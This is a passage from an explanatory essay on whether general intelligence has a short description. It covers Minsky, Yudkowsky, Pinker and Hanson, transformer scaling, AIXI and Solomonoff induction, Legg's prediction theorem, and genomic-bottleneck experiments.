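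Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* generalised from this experience. He used the word "agent" for any part of a mind simple enough to understand, and argued that intelligence comes from large numbers of agents that work in different ways. Some agents, which he called K-lines, record which other agents were active when a person solved a problem. When a similar problem comes up, the K-line switches those agents back on.

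Much of this diversity is learned. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of the book, Minsky lists eight sources of diversity. Only two are plainly innate: a set of instinctive "protominds" and the machinery left over from fish, reptiles and earlier mammals. Others include the many methods a person learns for each kind of goal, and the heritage of language and culture. One short learning algorithm could in principle produce most of this learned diversity. Minsky's theory describes an adult mind better than it describes the design that mind starts from.

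### Yudkowsky's complex set of principles

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and compared its parts to organs. The rest of the body stops working without a heart, even though the heart isn't specialised for hunting or any other task in the outside world. He thought a mind likewise needs many specialised subsystems that depend on one another.

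He blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain intelligence as a few equations explain the motion of objects. He called simple methods such as neural networks generic but not general. In his view, they became popular because a programmer could use them at once, without first building anything like a visual system or a hippocampus, so they spread whether or not they were the right way to build a mind.

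Yudkowsky argued that because natural selection can't plan ahead, human ancestors evolved one useful subsystem after another until, by accident, they had enough for general intelligence. Selection would have added new abilities to existing circuits, even where an engineer would have built something separate. This is a good reason to expect the brain's design to be untidy, but not to expect the same of every general intelligence. His later estimate that the brain's design fits in 25 megabytes did not contradict the paper, because 25 megabytes can hold a large number of principles.

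### Evidence from evolutionary psychology

Yudkowsky drew on the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who hold that evolution has no particular tendency to produce simple, general designs. Neural Networks and Deep Learning lists behaviours that researchers in this field have found in all cultures, including music, dance, swear words and a taboo on mother-son incest. Many evolutionary psychologists infer that the brain contains innate mechanisms for particular problems.

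Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only about one adult in ten correctly says that you must turn over E and 7 to check the rule. When the rule is that beer drinkers must be over a certain age, and the cards show people's drinks and ages, about three-quarters choose the right cards. Cosmides proposed that people have an evolved mechanism for catching cheats. Critics reply that the two puzzles are not equivalent, because people check whether a rule is true in the first and look for who is breaking it in the second.

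The result at least shows that human reasoning is less general than rocket engineering might suggest. The economist Robin Hanson goes further, arguing, in Luke Muehlhauser's summary, that people are bad at most mental tasks that did not matter to their ancestors. For example, most people need several minutes with pencil and paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers. But people can learn the method, and can also learn to solve Wason's card puzzle, and Byrnes's argument only requires that they can learn such things.

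People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. A single mechanism could explain this, but in 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many independent ones could too. If a mind has 1,000 independent modules of varying quality, and each task uses 300 chosen at random, two tasks will share about 90 modules, and the correlation between people's scores on them will be about 90/300, or 0.3. Hanson also thinks that many modules contribute to each task.

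### Pinker's objection

In an essay published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker questions whether general intelligence exists. He defines intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment. A clever strategy for winning a basketball game would be stupid if the goal were to lose, and could become useless if the rules changed. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that we will get better and better gadgets but no "wonder algorithm". He also asks why anyone would care whether the best driving system was a good babysitter.

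The conclusion doesn't follow from the definition, because one mechanism can serve many goals. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device that plays music, keeps a calendar, sends messages to friends and does difficult calculations. The sceptic might reasonably ask why anybody would expect one machine to do all that. Yet a universal computer does, and its basic design is very simple. The comparison is limited because people had to write a separate program for each use, whereas a general learner would have to acquire most of its programs itself.

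Defining general intelligence by the range of things a system can do avoids Pinker's other complaint, that definitions of it are either circular or mystical. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) notes that writers such as Kurzweil call a system narrow if it can do only a few things, however well it does them. By that standard, a single language model that translates, writes programs and explains chemistry is much less narrow than anything available in 2022. Pinker's view has held up better for driving, where developers still build specialised systems.

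### Hanson on content

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson argues that the broad abilities of future AI will come mainly from "vast mental content" and computing power, and only slightly from new architectures. One of his examples is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 with the help of a huge store of text. He doubts that one team could find an innovation powerful enough to take its system from insignificance to world domination within weeks.

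This is an objection to sudden progress more than to a short description. If a system's ability comes mostly from its content, its innate design could be very short. Hanson disagrees with a simple core for another reason. He expects a broadly able system to need many good modules, each of which somebody has to improve separately.

The evidence on content has been mixed. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as support for his side, and Hanson disagreed. Large language models fit Hanson's view better, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom* includes the judgement that the most useful systems lean heavily on imitating human experts and mostly don't produce new knowledge. The part about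 new knowledge is out of date, because in 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on language models, found a way to make 593 equal spheres touch a central one in 11-dimensional space, one more than the previous record.

### What a common cause would look like

Nielsen's reply to Minsky is that different brain regions could follow from common principles, just as the different motions of planets and comets follow from gravity. This shows only that a common cause is possible. Newton had much more than a resemblance to go on. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple on a tree. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate toward the Earth 1/3,600 as fast as the apple, or

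9.8 / 3,600 = 0.0027 metres per second squared.

That is the acceleration the Moon's orbit requires. A law that described apples also described the Moon, without any adjustment.

A comparable result for intelligence would be a learning rule that neuroscientists measured in one brain system and then used to predict how people learn something quite different, but nobody has done that yet. Another kind of evidence would be a program that learned unrelated subjects without being redesigned for each one, and AI researchers have come much closer to building that.

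### One method for text, images, sound and proteins

Most language models use the transformer, a design that represents its input as a list of items and passes them through many similar layers, where a mechanism called attention combines information from different items. Training adjusts the strength of the network's connections to reduce its errors, usually in predicting a missing item.

For text, the items are words or parts of words. In 2020, Google researchers cut pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each square as an item. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, turns short slices of sound into items and produces a transcript. ESM3, which Thomas Hayes and colleagues described in *Science* in 2025, learned by filling in hidden parts of proteins. It then designed a protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known glowing protein, and the protein glowed when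 the researchers made it.

One trained network can also cover several of these areas. In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used the same weights for 604 tasks, including captioning pictures, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Minsky's team had written hundreds of programs for its block-building robot, whereas Gato learned to stack blocks by the same method it used for everything else. However, much of Gato's training data came from other systems, each specialised in one task.

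A 2020 study by Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI compared transformers trained on text, images, video and mathematics. In each case, errors fell along the same type of curve as the computation increased. The best network size grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the computation, so ten times the computation called for a network about five times as large. Later work on text put the power nearer 0.5, so 0.7 is not a universal constant. Still, if each kind of data needed its own kind of learning, we would have little reason to expect such similar curves.

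These results are good evidence against Yudkowsky's 2002 view that a generic method could not become general, but weaker evidence about people. Pinker pointed out that GPT-3 learned from half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language in three years. Children must have better assumptions, a better learning method or more informative experience, and any of these might require more design. Similarly, when trained on about a million pictures, Google's image network did worse than networks built to assume that nearby pixels belong together. It overtook them only when trained on hundreds of millions.

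Later comparisons found that those older networks could match transformers on images when trained with similar amounts of data and computation. This favours Hanson's claim that architecture matters less than content and computing power. It also helps the case for a short description, because that case requires only one compact design that works, and there may be several.

Byrnes doesn't think language models have the simple core. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argued that they could not found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, and he expected they never would. If he is right, the success of transformers shows that compact learning methods can apply very broadly, but the method behind human intelligence is still missing.

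Adam Marblestone, one of Marcus's co-authors, takes a position between one mechanism and many. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he separates a learner's architecture and learning rule from its training signals, which determine what it learns to do. He thinks the brain probably has many specific signals that evolution built for different parts of the cortex. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches with a sense of what a good song sounds like and learns by trial and error to produce one. The bird could use the same learning method for every skill, but it needs a separate innate standard for song. If a brain had a thousand such standards and each took a kilobyte to specify, they would add a megabyte to its description, perhaps far more than the learning rule. AI developers also use different signals for different skills, such as automatic checks for mathematics and human ratings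 for conversation.

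## AIXI and formal definitions of universal intelligence

Genomes, brains and human abilities give only indirect evidence about how short a description of general intelligence could be, but Marcus Hutter tried to write one down. In 2000 he published AIXI, a one-line mathematical definition of an agent that earns the highest expected reward, on average, over every world that a computer could simulate. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter*, he claims that "intelligence can be explained or described in one single equation", much as a few laws of physics describe all of chemistry.

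AIXI combines two older ideas, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and the rule that an agent should choose the action with the highest expected reward.

### Prediction with every possible program

Suppose something prints bits one at a time and you want to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method assumes that an unknown program is producing the bits, and treats every program as a candidate. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ(q), which is the chance of producing it with ℓ(q) tosses of a fair coin. Each extra bit halves the weight. No valid program on the reference machine U is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

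The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of all programs whose output starts with x. As *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) sets out, two formulas are enough:

P(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), summed over every q for which U(q) starts with x

P(next symbol is a, given x) = P(xa) / P(x)

Imagine a toy machine with only three programs:

| Program | Length | Weight | Second symbol | Fifth symbol |
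|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Print 01 over and over | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then 1 for ever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 1 |

If the sequence begins 0101, all three programs predict the first symbol correctly. For the second, the shortest program has 32/41 of the total weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 78%. The symbol is actually 1, which eliminates the shortest program. The other two agree until the fifth symbol, where their weights are in a ratio of eight to one, so the method predicts 0 with a probability of 8/9, or 89%. On a real machine, infinitely many programs fit any finite sequence, and the probability can approach 100% but never reach it.

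The method makes few mistakes if the true program is short. Whenever it predicts a bit wrongly, it drops the programs that made the same prediction, which hold at least half of the remaining weight. After k mistakes, the remaining weight is at most 2^−k. The true program is never dropped, so if it is K bits long, the remaining weight is always at least 2^−K, and k cannot be greater than K. If the reference machine runs Haskell and the digits of pi come in binary, the 200-byte program that prints pi limits the method to at most 1,600 mistakes on the endless stream of digits.

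### From prediction to action

Hutter's agent works in steps. At each step it takes an action, and the world returns an observation and a reward. AIXI's action at step t is

a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_t + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^−ℓ(q)

The symbols mean the following:

- a_k, o_k and r_k are the action, observation and reward at step k. The present step is t, and m is the last step of the agent's life.
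- q is a program that could be running the world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m means that q, when it runs on the reference machine U and receives those actions, prints exactly those observations and rewards.
- Each Σ over o and r adds up the possible responses of the world, and each max picks the best action at a later step. The arg max at the front returns the best action itself, not its value.

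The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's, with actions as an extra input. Past observations and rewards are fixed, so only programs that reproduce the agent's whole history count. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Further left, the agent averages over what the world might do and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. The name comes from "AI" and the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the weighted mixture of programs. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives another common version, which sums over environments weighted by their Kolmogorov complexity and discounts distant rewards.

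A small example shows what the planning adds. An agent has pulled a left lever many times, and it always pays half a point. Two programs fit this history. One has 8/9 of the weight, and in it a right lever pays nothing. In the other, with 1/9 of the weight, the right lever pays a full point. If the agent has one pull left, the left lever is worth 0.5 and the right lever 0.11, so it pulls left. If it has m pulls left, it can try the right lever once and then keep to whichever lever is better. That is worth

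1/9 + (m − 1)(1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 0.5),

compared with 0.5m for always pulling left. Trying the right lever is better whenever m is greater than eight. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because the equation already gives exploring a value when the agent could use what it finds.

### A score for intelligence

In 2007 Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence, which they described as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For an agent with policy π, the score is

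Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

where μ runs over all computable environments, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment with a ten-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a twenty-bit description. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. The measure also gives one answer to Pinker's complaint that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, since it averages over all of them.

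These formulas encouraged people to expect a short algorithm. AIXI's equation has no separate parts for memory, vision, planning or curiosity, but an agent that satisfied it would do whatever those parts are for. Minsky, by contrast, needed hundreds of small programs to get a robot to stack blocks. The idea also had an influential supporter in industry, since Legg went on to co-found DeepMind.

But a short definition of the best behaviour doesn't amount to a short method, and the same is true of the one-line definition of Kolmogorov complexity. The score doesn't favour short methods either. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent can come as close as you like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in a table and doing anything afterwards, because rewards in the distant future count for so little. Such a table would be far from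 a compact algorithm, since with four possible responses from the environment at each step, it needs about a million entries for the eleventh step alone.

### What it would take to run AIXI

No computer can run AIXI. Adding up the weights requires determining which programs will eventually print the next symbol and which will run forever without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

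Hutter's own answer was a computable variant called AIXItl, where t limits computing time and l limits program length. It works like this:

1. List every program of up to l bits that takes the agent's history as input and returns an action along with an estimate of the future reward.
2. Search through all proofs up to some fixed length, and keep only those programs that provably never overestimate their reward.
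3. At each step, run every remaining program for up to t units of time, and take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the same limits that has such a proof, but it needs a computing time of about t × 2^l for each action. If l is 200 bits, which is 25 bytes or one short line of code, 2^l is about 1.6 × 10^60. A computer that ran a billion billion programs a second would need about 10^42 seconds for one action, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

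The code for AIXItl would still be short. Programmers have written proof checkers in a few hundred lines, and raising l from 200 bits to 500 million only means typing a larger number. With l at 500 million, AIXItl would match every 63-megabyte program that has the required proof. A short program can therefore do the work of a very long one if running time doesn't matter. This comes close to proving that general intelligence has a short description, but nobody knows whether a program with human abilities could have such a proof. AIXItl would also be too slow to use, which leaves open the more interesting question of whether a generally intelligent program could be both short and fast enough to use.

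Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, stress that other algorithms also approach AIXI as they get more computing time. They accept that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing time to improve steadily.

### When the choice of machine ruins the agent

A program's weight depends on its length, which depends on the reference machine. This does limited harm to Solomonoff's predictor. The invariance theorem implies that changing the machine changes the length of the true program by at most a constant, so the limit on mistakes rises by at most that constant. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

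The main example is the dogmatic prior. It can be built for any computable policy, such as doing nothing, by choosing a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one particular world, called "hell" in the paper. In hell, everything goes normally while the agent follows the policy, but if it ever does anything else, it gets zero reward forever. Hell has a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary mixture of all programs has a weight of ε/2, where ε is 0.01.

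Hell then has 99% of the combined weight. As long as the agent follows the policy, both alternatives predict the same observations, so no experience can shift the 99%. If the agent disobeys, it can expect at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 1%, of the maximum reward. AIXI therefore does nothing as long as doing nothing yields more than 1% of the maximum, even if pressing a button would give it the full reward. A predictor with the same false assumption would soon correct it, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicts, but AIXI would have to act to get the evidence.

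One of their corollaries, "Some AIXIs are Stupid", proves that with a bad enough machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value on the Legg–Hutter measure. If the measure is rigged instead, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest.

Allowing only natural machines, the ones with short interpreters, is a much weaker remedy here than for Kolmogorov complexity, where Rathmanner and Hutter proposed it, because the dogmatic machine could also qualify. An interpreter for the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, or about seven bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the interpreter has to contain the ordinary machine, the policy and the number ε. Tromp's smallest universal machine takes 232 bits, and the policy "do nothing" takes very few, so the total could be a few hundred bits. Kolmogorov expected differences of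 that size between reasonable machines. Leike and Hutter add that any such test only moves the problem to choosing which machine serves as the standard.

Adding exploration works better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a world at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if that world were real. Sooner or later it picks a world without hell and tries the button. Another agent, BayesExp, approaches the best possible reward on average over time, whatever the machine. Leike and Hutter warn that it has to take actions it calculates to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the guarantee by falling into a trap, because every action is equally good once the agent cannot escape.

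*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) replaces an absolute standard of simplicity with description length measured from an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner can already access. The text of *Hamlet* is long when written out in full, but a line of code is enough to specify it on a computer with internet access, and the title is enough for somebody who knows the play by heart. The paper proves that, from any vantage point, another predictor can beat Solomonoff's only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data.

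This is a good defence of Solomonoff's method as a standard for prediction, but it doesn't help count the bits in a design. A vantage point can hold a whole library, and a short program that draws on the library isn't a short description of intelligence, just as building a mind into a computer's circuits doesn't make the mind simple. In *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) goes further and rejects simplicity as the guide. He argues that a suitable interpreter can give any policy an equally simple form, so length alone doesn't indicate how well a policy will generalise. He would instead choose the policy that puts the weakest constraints on what can happen. In his experiments, policies chosen this way generalised at 110% to 500% of the rate of the simplest ones.

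AIXI's dependence on the choice of universal machine U moderately weakens the claim that intelligence has a short description. The claim requires only one good machine, and nobody has shown that ordinary programming languages are dogmatic. But the one-line equation doesn't specify U, so choosing it would be part of designing a successful AIXI. Specifying a suitable machine might take a few hundred bits, or it might take megabytes of assumptions about our world.

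### An agent outside its own world

In AIXI's equation, actions enter the world program from outside. AIXI only considers worlds that a computer could simulate, and since no computer can simulate AIXI, none of those worlds contains AIXI. A standard illustration is an anvil hanging over the agent's hardware. AIXI can predict how the anvil's fall would change its observations, but its equation assumes that it will keep choosing actions until step m. It also cannot correctly model a second AIXI.

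Cole Wyeth and Hutter found in 2025 that letting the agent predict its own actions along with everything else can go wrong. According to Suwandi's description of their result in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), predictions from a universal model of actions and responses together may lack the guarantees of a model that treats actions as inputs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a more thorough repair, in which agents reason about worlds that include other universal agents. Some repairs rely on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

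All this lengthens the theory by pages rather than megabytes, so it does little to weaken the idea that intelligence is simple to define. But it means the famous equation isn't yet the right definition for a physical agent.

### Legg's theorem on prediction

Solomonoff's predictor is simple and completely general, but it isn't computable. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that no computable predictor can be both simple and nearly as general.

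A predictor *learns* a sequence if, from some point on, it predicts every symbol correctly. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data. His theorem is that if a computable predictor p learns every sequence with Kolmogorov complexity up to n, then

K(p) > n − c

for some constant c. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any computable predictor p, there is a sequence that it never gets right. Run p to get its first prediction and print the opposite, then give p what you have printed so far, and print the opposite of its next prediction, and so on.
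2. A program for this sequence needs only p and a short instruction to reverse its answers. The sequence is therefore at most c bits more complex than p.
3. If p learns everything up to complexity n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. So p itself must have a complexity above n − c.

A predictor that first predicts 0 and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat is wrong at every step of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, even though the pattern is simple. Defeating a better predictor takes a more complex sequence, but the program that generates it is never much longer than the predictor. Legg also proved that the bound is nearly exact, because a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn every sequence up to complexity n.

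This result appears to be a serious objection to the thesis. Any predictor that fits in one megabyte fails to learn some sequence that a program of about one megabyte can generate, and a predictor that learned every sequence generated by programs of up to 63 megabytes would itself have to be about 63 megabytes long. Legg extended the conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

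The same paper shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, once n is large enough. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, and follows the first one in a fixed order that fits the data. This greatly weakens the case against a short predictor, because the sequences that demand a long one must take an enormous amount of computation to produce. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations in its history, which is less than 2^400. By that estimate, no natural process could have taken 2^n steps to produce the nth symbol for any n above 400.

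This short predictor is useless in practice, because after 100 symbols it may need 2^202 steps to predict the next one. Legg points out that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time. A program can run a predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, which takes little extra time, so every predictor that is both short and fast fails on some sequence that is also short and fast to generate.

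People fail on such sequences too. A modern cipher stretches a 32-byte secret key into a stream of bits that looks random. The program takes a few kilobytes and runs on a phone, but nobody is known to be able to predict the stream without the key. Human intelligence is evidently not general in Legg's sense, and a program that matched it wouldn't have to be either. The theorem rules out a small, computable program that can replace Solomonoff's predictor on every computable sequence, but it leaves open whether a small program could learn the patterns people can learn.

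Legg showed that no proof in a given formal system can establish that a particular predictor learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to *n*, once *n* exceeds a threshold he put on the order of 1,000 bits. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

In *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, Leshem (2026) shows how much generality a computable predictor can keep. He compares his predictor only with primitive-recursive forecasters. Roughly, these are programs in which every loop has a limit set before it begins, so they always finish. They include most prediction methods in practical use. His predictor mixes all of them, with starting weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. On any sequence, its average error ends up no worse than that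 of any forecaster in the class. The predictor has a short description, but its running time, like AIXItl's, can be extremely long.

### Approximations from 2011 to 2026

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical approximation of AIXI. It replaces the sum over all programs with a sum over context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of the most recent bits. There are far too many trees to list, but context tree weighting adds up their predictions in time proportional to the depth of the deepest tree. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for the sum over all programs. The agent plans by sampling possible futures at random instead of examining all of them. It learned tic-tac-toe, a small version of poker and a simplified Pac-Man without being told the rules.

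*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an alternative to AIXI called AIQI. AIQI predicts the reward that will follow each possible action, without modelling the world. It usually picks the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes as close to the best possible behaviour as one likes, provided that its predictor's set of hypotheses includes the true one. So there is more than one short definition of a universal agent. Unlike AIXI, however, AIQI can avoid an excellent first move forever if it learns from the records of a clumsy agent, because that agent usually made mistakes afterwards.

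They also built a version of AIQI with context trees and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three tasks: rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, the small poker game, and finding a goal on a grid of sixteen squares. AIQI did better for the same computing time, since it doesn't simulate dozens or hundreds of futures before each action. MC-AIXI-CTW can play these games perfectly, but needs orders of magnitude more computation. Researchers who build agents directly from the theory still test them on tasks this small, fifteen years after the first approximation.

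Neural networks offer another route. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs on a universal machine and trained several kinds of network to predict the output. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), transformers did best, though they got worse on sequences of lengths they had not seen in training. Also in 2024, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. It shrank pieces of photographs to 43% of their original size, compared with 59% for the specialised image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16%, compared with 30% for the specialised audio format FLAC. These percentages leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, which has 70 billion weights, but they show that a network can pick up regularities in data very different from most of what it was trained on.

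How close such a network comes to Solomonoff's ideal depends on what one asks of it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a trained predictor that is η bits worse than the ideal one, on average over environments in proportion to their weights. In a single environment of complexity K, its total error can be of the order of

K + η × 2^K.

Let η be a thousandth of a bit. The second term is then about 1 for an environment with K = 10, which hardly matters, but about a million for one with K = 30. An environment with K = 30 has a weight of about one in a billion, so it contributes almost nothing to the average, and training does little to correct mistakes there. The weighted average of the extra error over all environments is only on the order of η.

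Suwandi extends this to agents, whose actions affect which situations they encounter. If an agent visits a situation a hundred times as often as it appeared in the training data, the second term can grow a hundredfold. This is especially likely with a planner, because it seeks the situations where its model predicts the most reward, and some of those predictions are wrong. A learned approximation can therefore be excellent on average and still fail badly in unusual situations where the ideal would not.

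Some theorists think today's AI already approximates Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that the leading systems roughly do this, and Genewein and colleagues describe training on internet text as a version of universal compression with limited resources. They also say that Hutter's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which sets limits on every engine but doesn't explain how to build one.

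## Short learning programs and the long contents they acquire

A trained language model is far longer than the program that trained it. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Earlier that year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy presented in *microgpt* a 200-line program that trains a small model of the same general kind. At forty characters a line, the program takes about 8 kilobytes, so the weights of Kimi K3 are some 200 million times as long.

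A terabyte isn't short, so if general intelligence has a short description, it must describe something like Karpathy's program, and the rest must come from data or computation. The same issue arises with brains, because biologists disagree about how much an animal's brain contains before it learns anything.

### Innate skills in a small genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and little of it from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Animals also have too little time to learn as most artificial networks did in 2019. Engineers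 had used more than ten million labelled examples to train one system to answer questions about pictures. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need four months to collect that many.

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so evolution has to compress innate skills into wiring rules. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. He suspects the bottleneck helps, because rules short enough to fit in the genome are more likely to be general. In his view, training an artificial network replaces both evolution and childhood learning, since the network starts with random weights rather than inherited wiring.

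Zador therefore accepts that the brain's innate design is short, but he differs from Byrnes on what it contains. If most of the brain's share of the genome holds compressed skills such as walking and digging, the size of the genome is weak evidence of how long a general learning algorithm has to be.

He also wrote that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. Language models have since far surpassed four-year-olds in language and reasoning, though their structure takes little from the brain's wiring. This is evidence against his forecast for AI, but not against his account of mice and spiders.

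### Squeezing a trained network through a smaller one

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill can pass through such a bottleneck. Zador was one of the authors. They used a small network as the "genome" of a large one. In the simplest version, it worked like this:

1. Give every neuron in the large network a ten-bit label.
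2. Feed the labels of two neurons to the small network, which outputs the strength of the connection between them.
3. Train the large network on its task for a short time, then train the small network to reproduce the large one's weights.
4. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's output, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The genome had 1,973 weights and similar settings, and the large network built from it had 636,010. Before any further training, this network recognised 94% of new digits, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% for a fully trained network. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the skill depended on which neurons the weights connected.

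| Task | Size of the large network | Compression | Before training | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits, smaller genome | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
| *BeamRider*, a video game | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | nearly the full score | |
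| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to the full score | |

Compression had some other benefits. The uncompressed cheetah often earned its reward by tumbling on its head or sliding along on its back, whereas the compressed cheetah ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. A genome trained on photographs gave a network as good a start on recognising house numbers as the complete weights did, with 92 times fewer parameters. But a genome trained on digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes.

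To the researchers' surprise, the compressed networks for photographs started out ahead but learned no faster after that. Their genomes passed on a skill but didn't improve the ability to learn, which came from a training method written by people. The experiment therefore supports Zador's claim that a small genome can hold a lot of innate behaviour, but it doesn't show that a genome can hold a compact general learner.

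Shuvaev and colleagues' method is still a long way from encoding a brain. Fitting a 460-terabyte list of connections into 63 megabytes of functional DNA requires compression of about seven million to one. They point out that the method should scale well, because the labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Ten bits can tell 800 neurons apart, and 37 bits are enough for 100 billion. This puts the smallest possible genome within reach, but nobody knows whether a genome that small could specify a useful brain. The method also copies what the large network has learned back into its genome, which animals can't do. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) avoids that step by evolving the generator. It reports that one compact generator, tuned at only a few ages of a growing network, usually kept the network performing well at the ages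 in between.

### What lies beneath 200 lines

Karpathy's program includes everything training strictly requires: a way to turn text into numbers, a network similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, a procedure that works out how each weight affects the error, and a loop that adjusts the weights. He writes that "everything else is just efficiency". The model has only 4,192 weights, and after about a minute of training on a laptop it can invent plausible names.

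The 200-line program still needs Python, whose interpreter has several hundred thousand lines of code. But the interpreter runs any program and contains no design for a learner, and someone could rewrite the 200 lines for a much simpler machine in some tens of kilobytes. Most researchers build on PyTorch, a library of well over a million lines that takes up several gigabytes with support for graphics processors. Karpathy's earlier nanoGPT needs only about 600 lines on top of PyTorch to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in about four days on eight graphics processors.

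Karpathy's 200 lines don't use PyTorch, so the library isn't part of the shortest description of the method. It adds speed. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on an earlier Moonshot model, gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens of training data, where a token is a word or part of a word. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, the training takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Plain Python performs perhaps ten million a second, so it would need over nine billion years.

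| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's training program | 8 kilobytes |
| Functional part of the human genome | 55 to 83 megabytes |
| PyTorch with graphics support | several gigabytes |
| Weights of Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes |
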